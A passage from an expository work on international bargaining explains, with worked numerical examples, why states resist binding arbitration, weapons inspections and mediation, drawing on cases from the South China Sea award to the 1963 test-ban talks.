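China had a similar experience in the South China Sea. When it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, it accepted compulsory procedures for settling disputes, but in 2006 it used its right to exclude disputes over maritime boundaries, historic titles and military activities. In January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration that it had framed to avoid those subjects, asking, for example, whether certain reefs could generate maritime zones. China replied that the real issue was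 sovereignty and boundaries, and refused to take part. Under the convention, the tribunal could go ahead without China and rule on its own jurisdiction.

In July 2016 the tribunal decided nearly every point for the Philippines, including that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. China called the award void and kept its bases and patrols. It already occupied many of the disputed reefs, and the Philippines could not remove it by force, so at best a tribunal could have confirmed some of what China already had. Arguing its case in full might have limited China's losses, but taking part would have made the award harder to dismiss.

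### When leaders want someone else to decide

These episodes might be unusual, but Gent and Shannon (2011), in *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management*, analysed many attempts to settle territorial, maritime and river claims. They considered how much the issue mattered, what alternatives the parties had and how earlier negotiations had gone, and found that states with a greater need to keep control were less likely to choose a binding procedure. This matches the prediction from the arithmetic above, but the correlation can't easily separate fear of losing control from confidence that waiting or fighting will bring more.

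Some leaders want to give up control of the outcome because they would like to make a concession but can't be seen making it. Suppose a deal would give country A 55, and it expects 50 from fighting. Voters would punish A's leader for giving away the rest, and he counts that punishment as a loss of 8. He therefore values the deal at 47 and refuses it. If a court awards the same 55, he can blame the judges, and the punishment falls to 2. After the fee of 1 he is left with 52, so he goes to court.

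Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, called this "political cover" and tested it on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory. Leaders were more likely to choose a legal ruling when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the dispute mattered a lot to the public. In 1895, the Dominican Republic took the unusual step of holding a referendum on arbitrating its border with Haiti. Voters said the government should comply if it lost.

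Gent and Shannon treat an issue's importance as a reason to avoid binding procedures, while Allee and Huth find that public interest in an issue makes them more attractive. Both can be right, because an issue's value to the state can differ from its importance to voters. An island with a naval base is valuable to the state, which would lose a lot from a bad award. A strip of desert that appears in every school atlas may be worth very little to the state and still be impossible for a politician to sign away. Political cover helps a leader in the second situation who would accept a compromise if voters allowed it, but it doesn't help one who expects to keep the whole territory by waiting.

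Allee and Huth's result could also reflect democracies' greater trust in courts, since governments with strong oppositions tend to be democracies. But similar motives appear in trade. *Why Not Bargain* argues that World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings give a government facing a complaint political cover for unpopular concessions.

Trade is also the area where a great power has gone furthest in accepting binding arbitration. Thompson (2010) notes in *A Domestic Logic for International Delegation* that scholars usually expect powerful states to be the most reluctant to hand over authority, but the United States supported the WTO's more binding system for settling disputes. A country that loses a WTO case can keep the offending policy if it accepts limited retaliation, so it knows roughly how much it could lose at most. Even this limited risk became unacceptable to the United States, which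 blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019.

### Which disputes went to a binding ruling

Governments settled dozens of territorial disputes by arbitration or in court during the twentieth century, according to *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006). Some arbitrated disputes between rivals were serious. A history of Canada's boundaries digitised by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2017) says the quarrel over the North Atlantic fisheries had brought Britain and the United States to the verge of war several times before they agreed to arbitrate it in 1909.

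In most of the successful cases, the most a state could lose was limited. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States sought damages for Confederate warships built in British yards. It also wanted Britain to pay for having prolonged the Civil War, which could have come to an enormous sum, and Britain threatened to walk out. The arbitrators ruled that claim out before they heard the rest. Britain then lost and paid $15.5 million.

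Salisbury obtained similar protection in Guiana. He had objected that Venezuela's claim challenged titles that nobody had questioned for generations. Olney, in *Mr. Olney to Sir Julian Pauncefote*, asked whether Britain would arbitrate over the whole territory if both sides agreed beforehand that sixty years of occupation gave good title, and they settled on fifty years. Britain could then let a tribunal rule on settled districts as well, because it was unlikely to lose the ones that mattered most. In 1899 the tribunal awarded Britain most of the disputed land. The rule that protected Britain disadvantaged Venezuela, which declared the award void in 1962. Guyana took the matter to the ICJ in 2018.

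In the Alaska boundary dispute, the United States protected itself through the choice of judges. A letter in The Spectator (1905) recalls the magazine's claim that the United States would not send the dispute to the Hague tribunal because it touched American interests too closely. It did accept a tribunal of three members from each side, deciding by majority, under a 1903 convention published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Americans could lose only if one of their own three members voted against them. Summers notes that critics doubted the impartiality of one of the three, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge. The English member voted with the Americans, and the United States won most of what it wanted.

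These governments also knew which dispute they were submitting, so they could estimate their chances and draft the question before they signed. They could not do this under a treaty covering whatever disputes might arise. Because governments chose which disputes to submit, arbitration's good record in these cases is weak evidence of how it would have worked in the disputes they withheld, where the stakes were harder to limit and one side was often content to wait.

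Libya and Chad are the strongest counterexample to the view that states never submit a main dispute. They had fought a war in which the Aouzou Strip, a large piece of desert on their border, was a central issue. Chad's army routed the Libyans in 1987 but did not recover the strip, and in 1989 the two agreed to go to the ICJ if talks failed. In February 1994 the court awarded the whole strip to Chad, and Libya withdrew its troops by the end of May. Libya had held the territory, as China holds its reefs, but its recent defeat had shown how much it could lose by holding on to it.

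## Inspections that reveal military secrets along with compliance

Unlike an arbitrator, an inspector cannot award territory, so a state that admits inspectors keeps control over its dispute but gives up information. An inspector who tours a missile factory to check that it isn't making banned missiles will also see the permitted ones, the machinery and the guard posts. Access that proves compliance can also expose secrets a rival could exploit. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

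Arms races pose the same puzzle as wars, since two rivals could agree on the balance of power the race would produce and avoid paying for the weapons. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove it isn't cheating could let inspectors go wherever they like, and they try to explain why states don't do this.

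### How much A needs to see

The model has two states: A, which watches, and B, which may arm. In each period A either fights or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. "Fighting" covers any costly response to B's arming, including war, sanctions and an arms build-up. B decides whether to allow monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in a new weapon. The investment costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, A finds out at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so if B allows monitoring.

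Without a deal, B arms and stays closed to inspection, because anything A learned would help A in a fight. B isn't trying to hide the arming itself, which A already expects.

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A gives it a better share in return. In the opening example A and B expect 50 and 30 from fighting over something worth 100, so A can offer B up to 50. Suppose an attempt to arm costs B 2 and has a 20 per cent chance of working, after which B could get 80. If the attempt fails and A detects it, they fight and B gets 30. If it fails and A misses it, B still has the 50 from the deal. With *d* as A's chance of detecting a failed attempt, cheating is worth this much to B:

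−2 + (0.2 × 80) + 0.8 × [30*d* + 50(1 − *d*)] = 54 − 16*d*

Compliance is worth 50, so B complies if *d* is at least 0.25. That 25 per cent is the required minimum for monitoring. In general, leaving out the discounting of future gains, A can offer B enough to keep it honest if

[*λ* + *d*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

where *λ* is the chance that arming works, *S* is what the pair save by not fighting (20 here), *G* is how much better off B would be armed than in a fight today (50), and *k* is the cost of trying. The minimum rises if arming works faster or matters more. With a 30 per cent chance of success, A would need to detect half of all failed attempts.

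If state A can already tell through spies and satellites whether state B is complying, the two can make a deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which B lets A see more.

### How much B can afford to show

Suppose inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn where B keeps its command posts, which raises A's chance of winning a war from 60 to 85 per cent. A now expects 85 − 10 = 75 from fighting and can demand at least that much, so B keeps at most 25. Without inspections, B could have expected 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting. B therefore refuses them, even if it does not intend to cheat.

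If inspection raises A's chance of winning by *r* points, A can demand 50 + *r*, which leaves B at most 50 − *r*. B needs at least 30, so it can accept a rise of up to 20 points, equal to the total damage a war would do to the two sides. If a war would do only 3 points of damage to each side, B could accept a rise of only 6.

A could promise beforehand not to use what it learns, but B cannot hold it to that promise. This is another commitment problem, and B can protect itself only by limiting what the inspectors see. The limit is tighter in the full model because B has a better alternative than fighting at once. It can expel the inspectors and try to arm before A reacts. On the figures above, that option is worth −2 + (0.2 × 80) + (0.8 × 30) = 38 to B, so B would accept a rise of only 12 points.

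A deal therefore needs enough monitoring for A to trust B, but not so much that B can no longer trust A. Suppose that A needs at least a 25 per cent chance of catching B cheating, and its satellites provide 10 per cent, so inspectors must add at least 15 points. If each of those points also raises A's chance of winning a war by two points, the inspectors raise it by at least 30, and no level of inspection will satisfy both sides. If each raises it by only a fifth of a point, the inspectors can add the required 15 points while raising A's chance of winning by only 3, and a deal is possible.

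Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so A would lose nothing by trying one. In the model, then, the fear of cheating blocks a deal only when the inspections needed to detect cheating would endanger the inspected state.

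The risk that an inspection will reveal military secrets depends on the weapon and on what else is nearby. Inspectors visit a few large reactors and enrichment plants to confirm that a state isn't producing plutonium or enriched uranium for bombs. Confirming that it isn't turning existing material into bombs may require visits to many military bases, because that work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race for superintelligent AI, summarises a related argument by Vaynman and Volpe that inspectors have to look harder when a military technology closely resembles a civilian one, and see more secrets when a state has built the technology into many of its other activities.

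The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme opened reactors and centrifuge plants to close inspection but gave inspectors no easy access to military bases, where they might have identified targets for American bombers. Critics called this limit a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran would probably have refused a deal without it.

### Iraq's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent an inspection body called UNSCOM to check. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. The UN withdrew them at the end of 1998, and efforts to send inspectors back were still deadlocked 18 months later, according to *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter, 2000). In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end weapons programmes that no longer existed.

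The United States could not have relied on its own intelligence. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, and outsiders learned the truth only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A convincing inspection would have had to cover Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was in charge of concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also ran his personal security. He had good reason to fear that inspections would help the United States overthrow him, because the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams.

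Coe and Vaynman report that almost every visit Iraq obstructed was to a site of this kind. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. By then Iraq had no weapons to hide, so hidden weapons can't explain the obstruction.

But Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Permanent inspections would have prevented that, so Saddam had a reason to refuse them besides protecting his secrets. Coe and Vaynman probably go too far in claiming that he would have had no reason to refuse without the trade-off.

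He also seems to have thought that refusing was fairly safe. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), the worst he expected for delaying inspectors was continued sanctions and very limited strikes. He also felt that Washington must know the state of his weapons programmes. If so, opening the palaces would have meant risking his life to prove something he thought the Americans already knew. Saddam understood the danger of inspections better than outsiders did, but he badly underestimated the danger of refusing them. American analysts had come to treat his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

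In principle, an independent inspector could remove the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting military secrets by telling the rival only whether a state is complying. Engineers have tried to build machines that do the same for nuclear warheads. But the inspected state has to believe that its rival has not infiltrated the inspection team. UNSCOM, the UN body that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes, was supposed to be independent, but Iraq's rival had infiltrated it.

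### Battleships and missile silos

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, but they never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. The naval treaties had no inspectors and did not need them, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty advised that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". Spies might not notice that a ship was slightly too heavy, but they would notice a fleet of extra ships.

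Soldiers and aircraft were much harder to count. A country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, as Allied inspectors had done in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned ministers in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. The United States similarly did not want Japan to study its defences in the Philippines.

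The British case doesn't fit the model exactly, because Britain wanted to keep some of these secrets from a friend. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925 Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show France that the guarantee was worthless. France was not going to use that discovery to attack Britain, but it could still have hurt Britain by weakening the alliances that were holding Germany back. The trade-off may therefore apply more broadly than a model of two enemies allows.

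Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for another explanation, that the powers limited ships because they saw them as offensive weapons. Each government argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive, and they never agreed on a definition of an offensive weapon.

In 1964, during the Cold War, the United States proposed freezing the numbers of nuclear missiles, bombers and missile defences on both sides, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union rejected the inspectors. American officials privately didn't want them either, since Soviet visitors might learn about the design of American warheads. In 1972 the two countries limited missile launchers in SALT I without inspectors, because the United States now thought its satellites were good enough to monitor Soviet launchers. The agreement calls satellites and similar methods "national technical means" of verification.

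A freeze in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union far behind in missile numbers, but by 1972 it had caught up. American reconnaissance satellites had also been flying since 1960. For both reasons, the timing is weaker evidence for the model than the choice of what to limit. Satellites could see silos and submarines but could not count the missiles themselves, so negotiators gave up on limiting missiles and limited launchers instead.

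*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out that nuclear agreements have focused on delivery systems because these are relatively easy to observe. Limits on the warheads themselves would require checks that nuclear states consider too revealing.

### The sensor at the factory gate

In 1980 the superpowers began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, such as the Soviet SS-20s aimed at western Europe. The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites could easily miss them. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks broke down in 1983.

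When talks resumed and a deal began to look possible, American officials thought harder about what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States, including stealth technology and advanced radar. The American plan got the nickname "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the Kellogg's factory that made the cereal. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspections altogether. The United States had found it easy to demand terms it could not accept itself while it expected the Soviet Union to refuse them.

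The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned these missiles and used narrower checks. One Soviet factory posed a problem because it had made the SS-20 and would go on making the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked very similar. Opening each canister would have shown American inspectors far more of the SS-25 than the Soviet Union could accept. The two missiles had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the closed canister. Inspectors could then tell whether a missile was an SS-20 without learning much else about it.

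Each side also let the other inspect declared sites, some at short notice. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some missiles, but they thought the checks were good enough. This fits the model, in which the detection rate has to reach a required minimum that can be well below 100 per cent. But the scanner didn't end the arguments. Soviet officials later complained that its images covered several centimetres more of the missile than the treaty allowed.

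Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much harm inspections would do. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Akhromeyev, objected to inspections of conventional forces because foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians outvoted him. They now thought the army was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The foreign minister, Shevardnadze, later called the resistance to inspections "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access to the inside of missile factories, when the Americans had asked only to stand at the gate.

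Some of these offers were probably bluffs. But if Shevardnadze was right, the army had exaggerated the danger inspections posed to the country because exposure would embarrass the generals, and earlier Soviet refusals were partly a mistake. Both the scanner and the politicians changed between the failed talks and the successful ones, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the breakthrough. The politicians also overruled Akhromeyev on conventional forces, and the scanner can't have been the reason, because it had no use there.

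### Three inspections a year, or seven?

In the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, the two sides accepted at times that there should be some inspections but could not agree on how many. Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that the scientists concluded 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But an earthquake can look like an explosion, and someone would have to visit the site to be sure which it was. The scientists estimated, in a report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would be indistinguishable from underground tests of about five kilotons.

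The superpowers stopped testing that autumn and spent more than four years bargaining over the visits. The numbers in the table come from TIME's chronology of the talks and Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963).

| Date | Yearly inspections the US wanted | Yearly inspections the USSR offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
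| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

The American negotiator Arthur Dean explained the larger numbers in a letter sent as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). The United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists thought their country had at most 60 such events a year, which implied 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, which could raise the number of inspections to 20. Dean told the Soviet side that a quota of three would in practice be a quota of one, because the United States would always want to keep an inspection in reserve for the rest of the year, and each time it used one there would be an argument about the others.

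Part of the American demand rested on an error. Early in 1959 the United States announced that new data made underground tests much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The Air Force analysts behind this claim had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that it took several years for a review to find the mistake.

The difference between three inspections and seven still mattered to the Americans. Suppose that ten out of 60 suspicious events were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and recognised every test they visited. Three visits would give them a 43 per cent chance of catching at least one test, seven a 74 per cent chance and twelve a 91 per cent chance. Using other intelligence to choose sites could improve the odds for any number of visits.

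It is harder to see why the risk of revealing military secrets mattered so much to the Soviet Union. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". American officials did hope to learn more than whether the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons; Eisenhower saw inspection as a way to get qualified observers into a closed country. But by late 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared, so the Americans already knew part of the secret. Kennedy also offered to accept any reasonable precautions to stop inspectors from spying on the way to a site, and thought the two sides could agree on how to handle sensitive defence installations.

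Four extra visits would probably have revealed little that the first three did not. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued at the time that the gap could not be a substantive issue for either country. That was a fair point about the Soviet Union, but the detection figures show it was wrong about the Americans. The trade-off can explain why Khrushchev disliked inspections of any kind, but it explains less well why he would risk a treaty over the fourth. He told Kennedy in January 1963 that inspections were unnecessary and that he had accepted two or three only for the sake of an agreement, so he may have felt that he had already made his concession.

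Kennedy admitted in his letter that he was not sure he fully understood why inspections caused Khrushchev such difficulty. He was willing to go down to six or even five, but Khrushchev didn't move. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty had no inspectors because each country could watch for the banned tests by itself. This result fits the model closely, since the parties limited what they could check unilaterally and continued testing underground, which became routine.

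### Did domestic politics matter more?

The partial ban also suited the American military. Miller (1984) argues in *Politics over Promise* that Kennedy wanted a complete ban but settled for a partial one because he couldn't persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to support a complete one, and he didn't think the Senate would ratify a treaty they opposed. In April 1963 the Chiefs said the United States needed "an energetic test program in all environments" to stay ahead. They accepted the partial ban on conditions that included continued testing. Miller thinks domestic politics has held back arms control at least as much as any other obstacle.

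If Miller is right, a government's complaints about verification may not be its real reason for refusing. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* gives an example from SALT I. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, recalled that President Nixon had told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept this condition. The American military wanted these missiles, and Miller reports that Nixon thought he would have to give up too much to win its support for a ban. SIPRI counts 20 American proposals with intrusive checks and six Soviet ones, but warns that both countries often made proposals they knew the other would reject.

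The same tactic turned up later, when the superpowers renegotiated the checks on two other nuclear testing treaties between 1982 and 1990. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) concludes that these talks produced useful new procedures but also showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political purposes.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels over arms control are largely quarrels about monitoring. Hawks think the other side is likely to cheat and that cheating would do great harm, so they want a high detection rate. Doves would accept a lower one. If inspection exposed no secrets, both governments could accept whatever level of inspection satisfied the most suspicious hawk, and the quarrel would end. Even someone who wants military superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, through a deal if one is available.

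This reply works for hawks who worry about Soviet cheating, but less well for the Joint Chiefs of 1963, who also wanted to test weapons themselves. Even if inspectors had watched every square mile of the Soviet Union, the Chiefs would still have had to give up their own tests. Kennedy could in principle have offered them something in return, but a president may not have anything that generals value as much. Coe and Vaynman's model, like Fearon's, treats each state as a single actor, so it leaves out this problem.

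Several causes could also be at work in the same talks. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists three that troubled the negotiations of 1958 to 1961: doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing, and the wish to win the contest for public opinion. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

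If a state refuses inspections because it fears exposure, it should object most to the checks that reveal most and accept a check that reveals less. This seems to fit Iraq, which obstructed visits to the sites that mattered for Saddam's safety, and the superpowers, which accepted the INF checks after narrowing them. If a state is using verification as an excuse, it should find a new objection when the old one weakens. The dispute over a complete test ban looks more like this. By the 1990s monitors could very probably detect an explosion of more than a kiloton anywhere, according to Burr and Montford, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provided for on-site inspections. When the Senate rejected the treaty, opponents still said that nobody could verify it, but they also argued that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads.

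## What proposing, accepting or refusing a tool tells the other side

Inspectors can look for themselves, but mediators mostly have to rely on what the parties tell them. Each party has a reason to exaggerate, because its answers affect the terms the mediator proposes.

### The most that any mediator can achieve

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller with one object and a buyer who may want it. Only the seller knows the lowest price worth accepting, and only the buyer knows the highest price worth paying. Settling a lawsuit is similar, because the claimant in effect sells the claim to the defendant.

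Ideally, the buyer and seller would trade whenever the buyer's value is above the seller's cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite asked whether any procedure could achieve this on three conditions: honesty is each side's best policy if the other is honest, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts in money. They proved that none can if the ranges of possible costs and values overlap and every cost or value within its range is possible. The proof also covers haggling and sealed bids, because a mediator could ask the two sides for their true cost and value and then make the moves they would have made in any bargaining game. So if no honest mediation can achieve the ideal, no other bargaining can either.

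Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If a mediator charged the buyer the cost the seller reports and paid the seller the value the buyer reports, neither could get a better price by lying. But if the cost is 40 and the value is 60, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 60, and the mediator has to cover the difference of 20. Over many pairs, the mediator would lose an average of 16.7 per pair, and its total losses would equal the total gains from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade with a smaller subsidy.

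Without a subsidy, the best procedure completes a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, a quarter of the range. The average gain is then 9/64 of the range, about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, calculates that about 28 pairs in 100 trade, although 50 should. The parties miss almost half of the worthwhile deals, but only those worth less than 25.

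A buyer and a seller can do as well without a mediator as with one. Each writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone, a seller with a cost of 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer with a value of 60 offers about 48, so they miss a deal worth 20. Even a perfect mediator could not save deals like this one without losing more value on other deals.

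Real bargainers may do worse, which gives a mediator something to improve. Crawford considers traders who expect the other side to name a price at random. They demand too much and trade only if the gap is at least 50, but would trade at a gap of 25 under the procedure that rewards honesty. Traders who think one step further expect an opponent this aggressive and soften their demands. They already trade at a gap of about 17, so they would make fewer deals under the same procedure.

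Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that even with private information of this kind, the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, whatever the odds of different costs and values. In the worst cases it secures barely more than half. A profit-seeking mediator who controls the only channel between the parties secures less of the gains than the best procedure would. In the example above, Myerson and Satterthwaite find that such a mediator would allow a trade only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by at least 50.

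The impossibility result also holds only when it is uncertain whether any deal would suit both sides. In the earlier example, a mediator could have proposed 60, which suited both sides whether B's cost of fighting was 10 or 2. But A expected 65 from taking the risk of demanding 70, so it would have refused to be bound by the mediator's proposal.

The result also depends on the assumption that people know from the start what a settlement is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) drops this assumption and models a mediator who repeatedly meets each side in private and helps it gradually discover what a settlement is worth. In this model, the parties can always reach an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation can't guarantee.

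### What a refusal gives away

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, a seller who walks away keeps the object. But rivals who refuse a tool usually still have to face each other in court, in a market or in a war, and each will act on what the refusal reveals. They can also misread the refusal, as American analysts misread Saddam Hussein's obstruction of weapons inspectors.

CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, which describes an EU-funded research project on refusals, compares the problem to a couple who discuss marriage and fail to agree. They are as free as before, but if one took a hard line, the other may now have doubts about the relationship.

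Sometimes a good agreement is possible only if some parties refuse it. *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* (Celik and Peters, 2011) shows this with two firms that could form a cartel. The price falls as their total output rises. Everyone knows firm 1's costs, but only firm 2 knows whether its own costs are low or too high for it to produce profitably. The two possibilities are equally likely. If either firm rejects the cartel, they compete.

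If one unit of profit in the model is worth £1 million, firm 1 can expect to make £14,745 if it competes without knowing firm 2's costs. If it knew them, it would make £22,500 against a high-cost rival and £6,944 against a low-cost one, an average of £14,722. Firm 1 therefore does slightly worse on average by learning firm 2's costs, because firm 2 would know that it had learned them. A low-cost firm 2 would then expect firm 1 to cut production, and would produce more itself.

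Now a mediator proposes that firm 1 shut down and that firm 2 produce as a monopolist and pay firm 1 £6,944. Only a low-cost firm 2 accepts, since a high-cost one would lose money on every sale, so firm 2's vote reveals its costs. Firm 1 votes at the same time. If it votes no, it will compete against a rival whose costs it has just learned, and it expects to earn £14,722. If it votes yes, it gets £6,944 when firm 2 accepts and £22,500 when firm 2 refuses, which also averages £14,722, so it is willing to accept.

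If the mediator had instead written terms that firm 2 would accept whatever its costs, firm 1 would learn nothing from firm 2's vote. Firm 1 could then vote no and expect £14,745 without knowing firm 2's costs, so the mediator would have to offer it at least that much. The cheaper deal works only because firm 2 refuses it half the time. The two firms lose nothing when firm 2 refuses, because a high-cost firm 2 leaves the market to firm 1 anyway, though an outsider might conclude that the mediator had failed. The difference in this example is only £23, or 0.15 per cent of firm 1's profit, so the example proves that the effect exists but doesn't show that it matters much in practice.

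Refusing can bring the refuser a much larger advantage. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) assumes that a party that sees its rival reject a proposal asks what kind of rival would gain by rejecting it. In one example, a claimant sues over losses of either £2,000 or £2,400, and only the claimant knows which. The defendant is either 40 or 60 per cent to blame, and only the defendant knows which. In each case the two values are equally likely. A court would discover both figures and make the defendant pay its share of the losses, but a trial costs each side £900. A mediator proposes that the defendant pay £1,000.

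| Defendant's share of blame | Pays if it settles | Expects to pay if it refuses and the claimant infers nothing | Expects to pay if it refuses and the claimant infers 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | £1,000 | £1,780 | £930 |
| 60 per cent | £1,000 | £2,220 | £1,170 |

If the claimant infers nothing from a refusal, it expects to win half of its losses, which is at least £1,000, so it sues. Both kinds of defendant would then rather settle. But if the claimant takes a refusal to mean that the defendant is 40 per cent to blame, a claimant who lost £2,000 expects to win only £800 and drops the case. This halves the risk of a trial, so the defendant with the better case refuses to settle. The other defendant still prefers to settle, because an even chance of a trial would cost it more than £1,000. The claimant is therefore right to infer a strong defence from a refusal, and the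 proposal fails even though everyone would have accepted it if the claimant inferred nothing from refusals.

Cramton and Palfrey also describe a case in which a refusal would hurt the refuser. If a seller rejects a proposed price, the buyer and seller can go to costly arbitration only if both agree. Rejecting the price suggests that the seller values the object highly, so the buyer expects to gain less from a trade and is less willing to pay for arbitration. This gives the seller an extra reason to accept the first proposal.

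### Disguising who refused

A mediator could make refusals harder to interpret by faking some of them. The mediator in Correia-da-Silva's *Trembling mechanisms* might be a lawyer or a piece of software. If the scheme were applied to the lawsuit, defendants would tell the mediator in private how much they are to blame. When a defendant admits to 60 per cent of the blame, the mediator would occasionally tell the claimant that the defendant has refused, and the case would go to court.

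If real defendants always accept, every refusal the claimant hears about is fake and concerns a defendant who is 60 per cent to blame. The claimant couldn't distinguish a real refusal by a defendant who is 40 per cent to blame from one of these fakes, and would sue. That defendant would expect to pay £1,780 if it refused, so it settles. The fakes can be very rare, which keeps their cost down, but the mediator has to choose terms that leave defendants willing to admit how far they are to blame. *Self-rejecting mechanisms* (Correia-da-Silva, 2020), the published version, calls these fakes self-rejections.

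The trick fails if a party can prove that its refusal is genuine, which a government could do by refusing in public. The parties must also agree to use a mediator who will sometimes lie about them. Mediators in lawsuits often use a more honest method. They propose the same figure to both sides, ask each for a private yes or no, and report a deal only if both say yes. A party that said no never learns whether the other was willing.

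### When a go-between helps

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, argue that confidential meetings with a mediator don't solve the problem of lying. Suppose the mediator asks B whether its cost of fighting is 10 or 2. If the mediator will pass the answer on and A will believe it, B will say 2 even if its cost is 10, just as it would have told A. If the mediator will keep the answer secret, B can safely tell the truth, but A learns nothing and still demands 70.

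Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator who knows only what the two sides reveal makes no difference, as long as each side's secrets concern its own costs or resolve and both remain free to fight. This holds whatever the mediator wants and however often the mediator travels between them. Robert Gates had outside information when he visited India and Pakistan for the United States during their 1990 crisis. He could tell both governments what American intelligence and war games implied about a war.

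The paper also reanalysed a dataset of 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only relayed information, with no independent source of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. This is weaker support than the proof, because mediators may get the disputes that are hardest to settle.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, reach the opposite conclusion because they assume a different kind of secret. In their model, each side privately knows whether it is strong or weak, and the rival's strength affects what each side could win by fighting.

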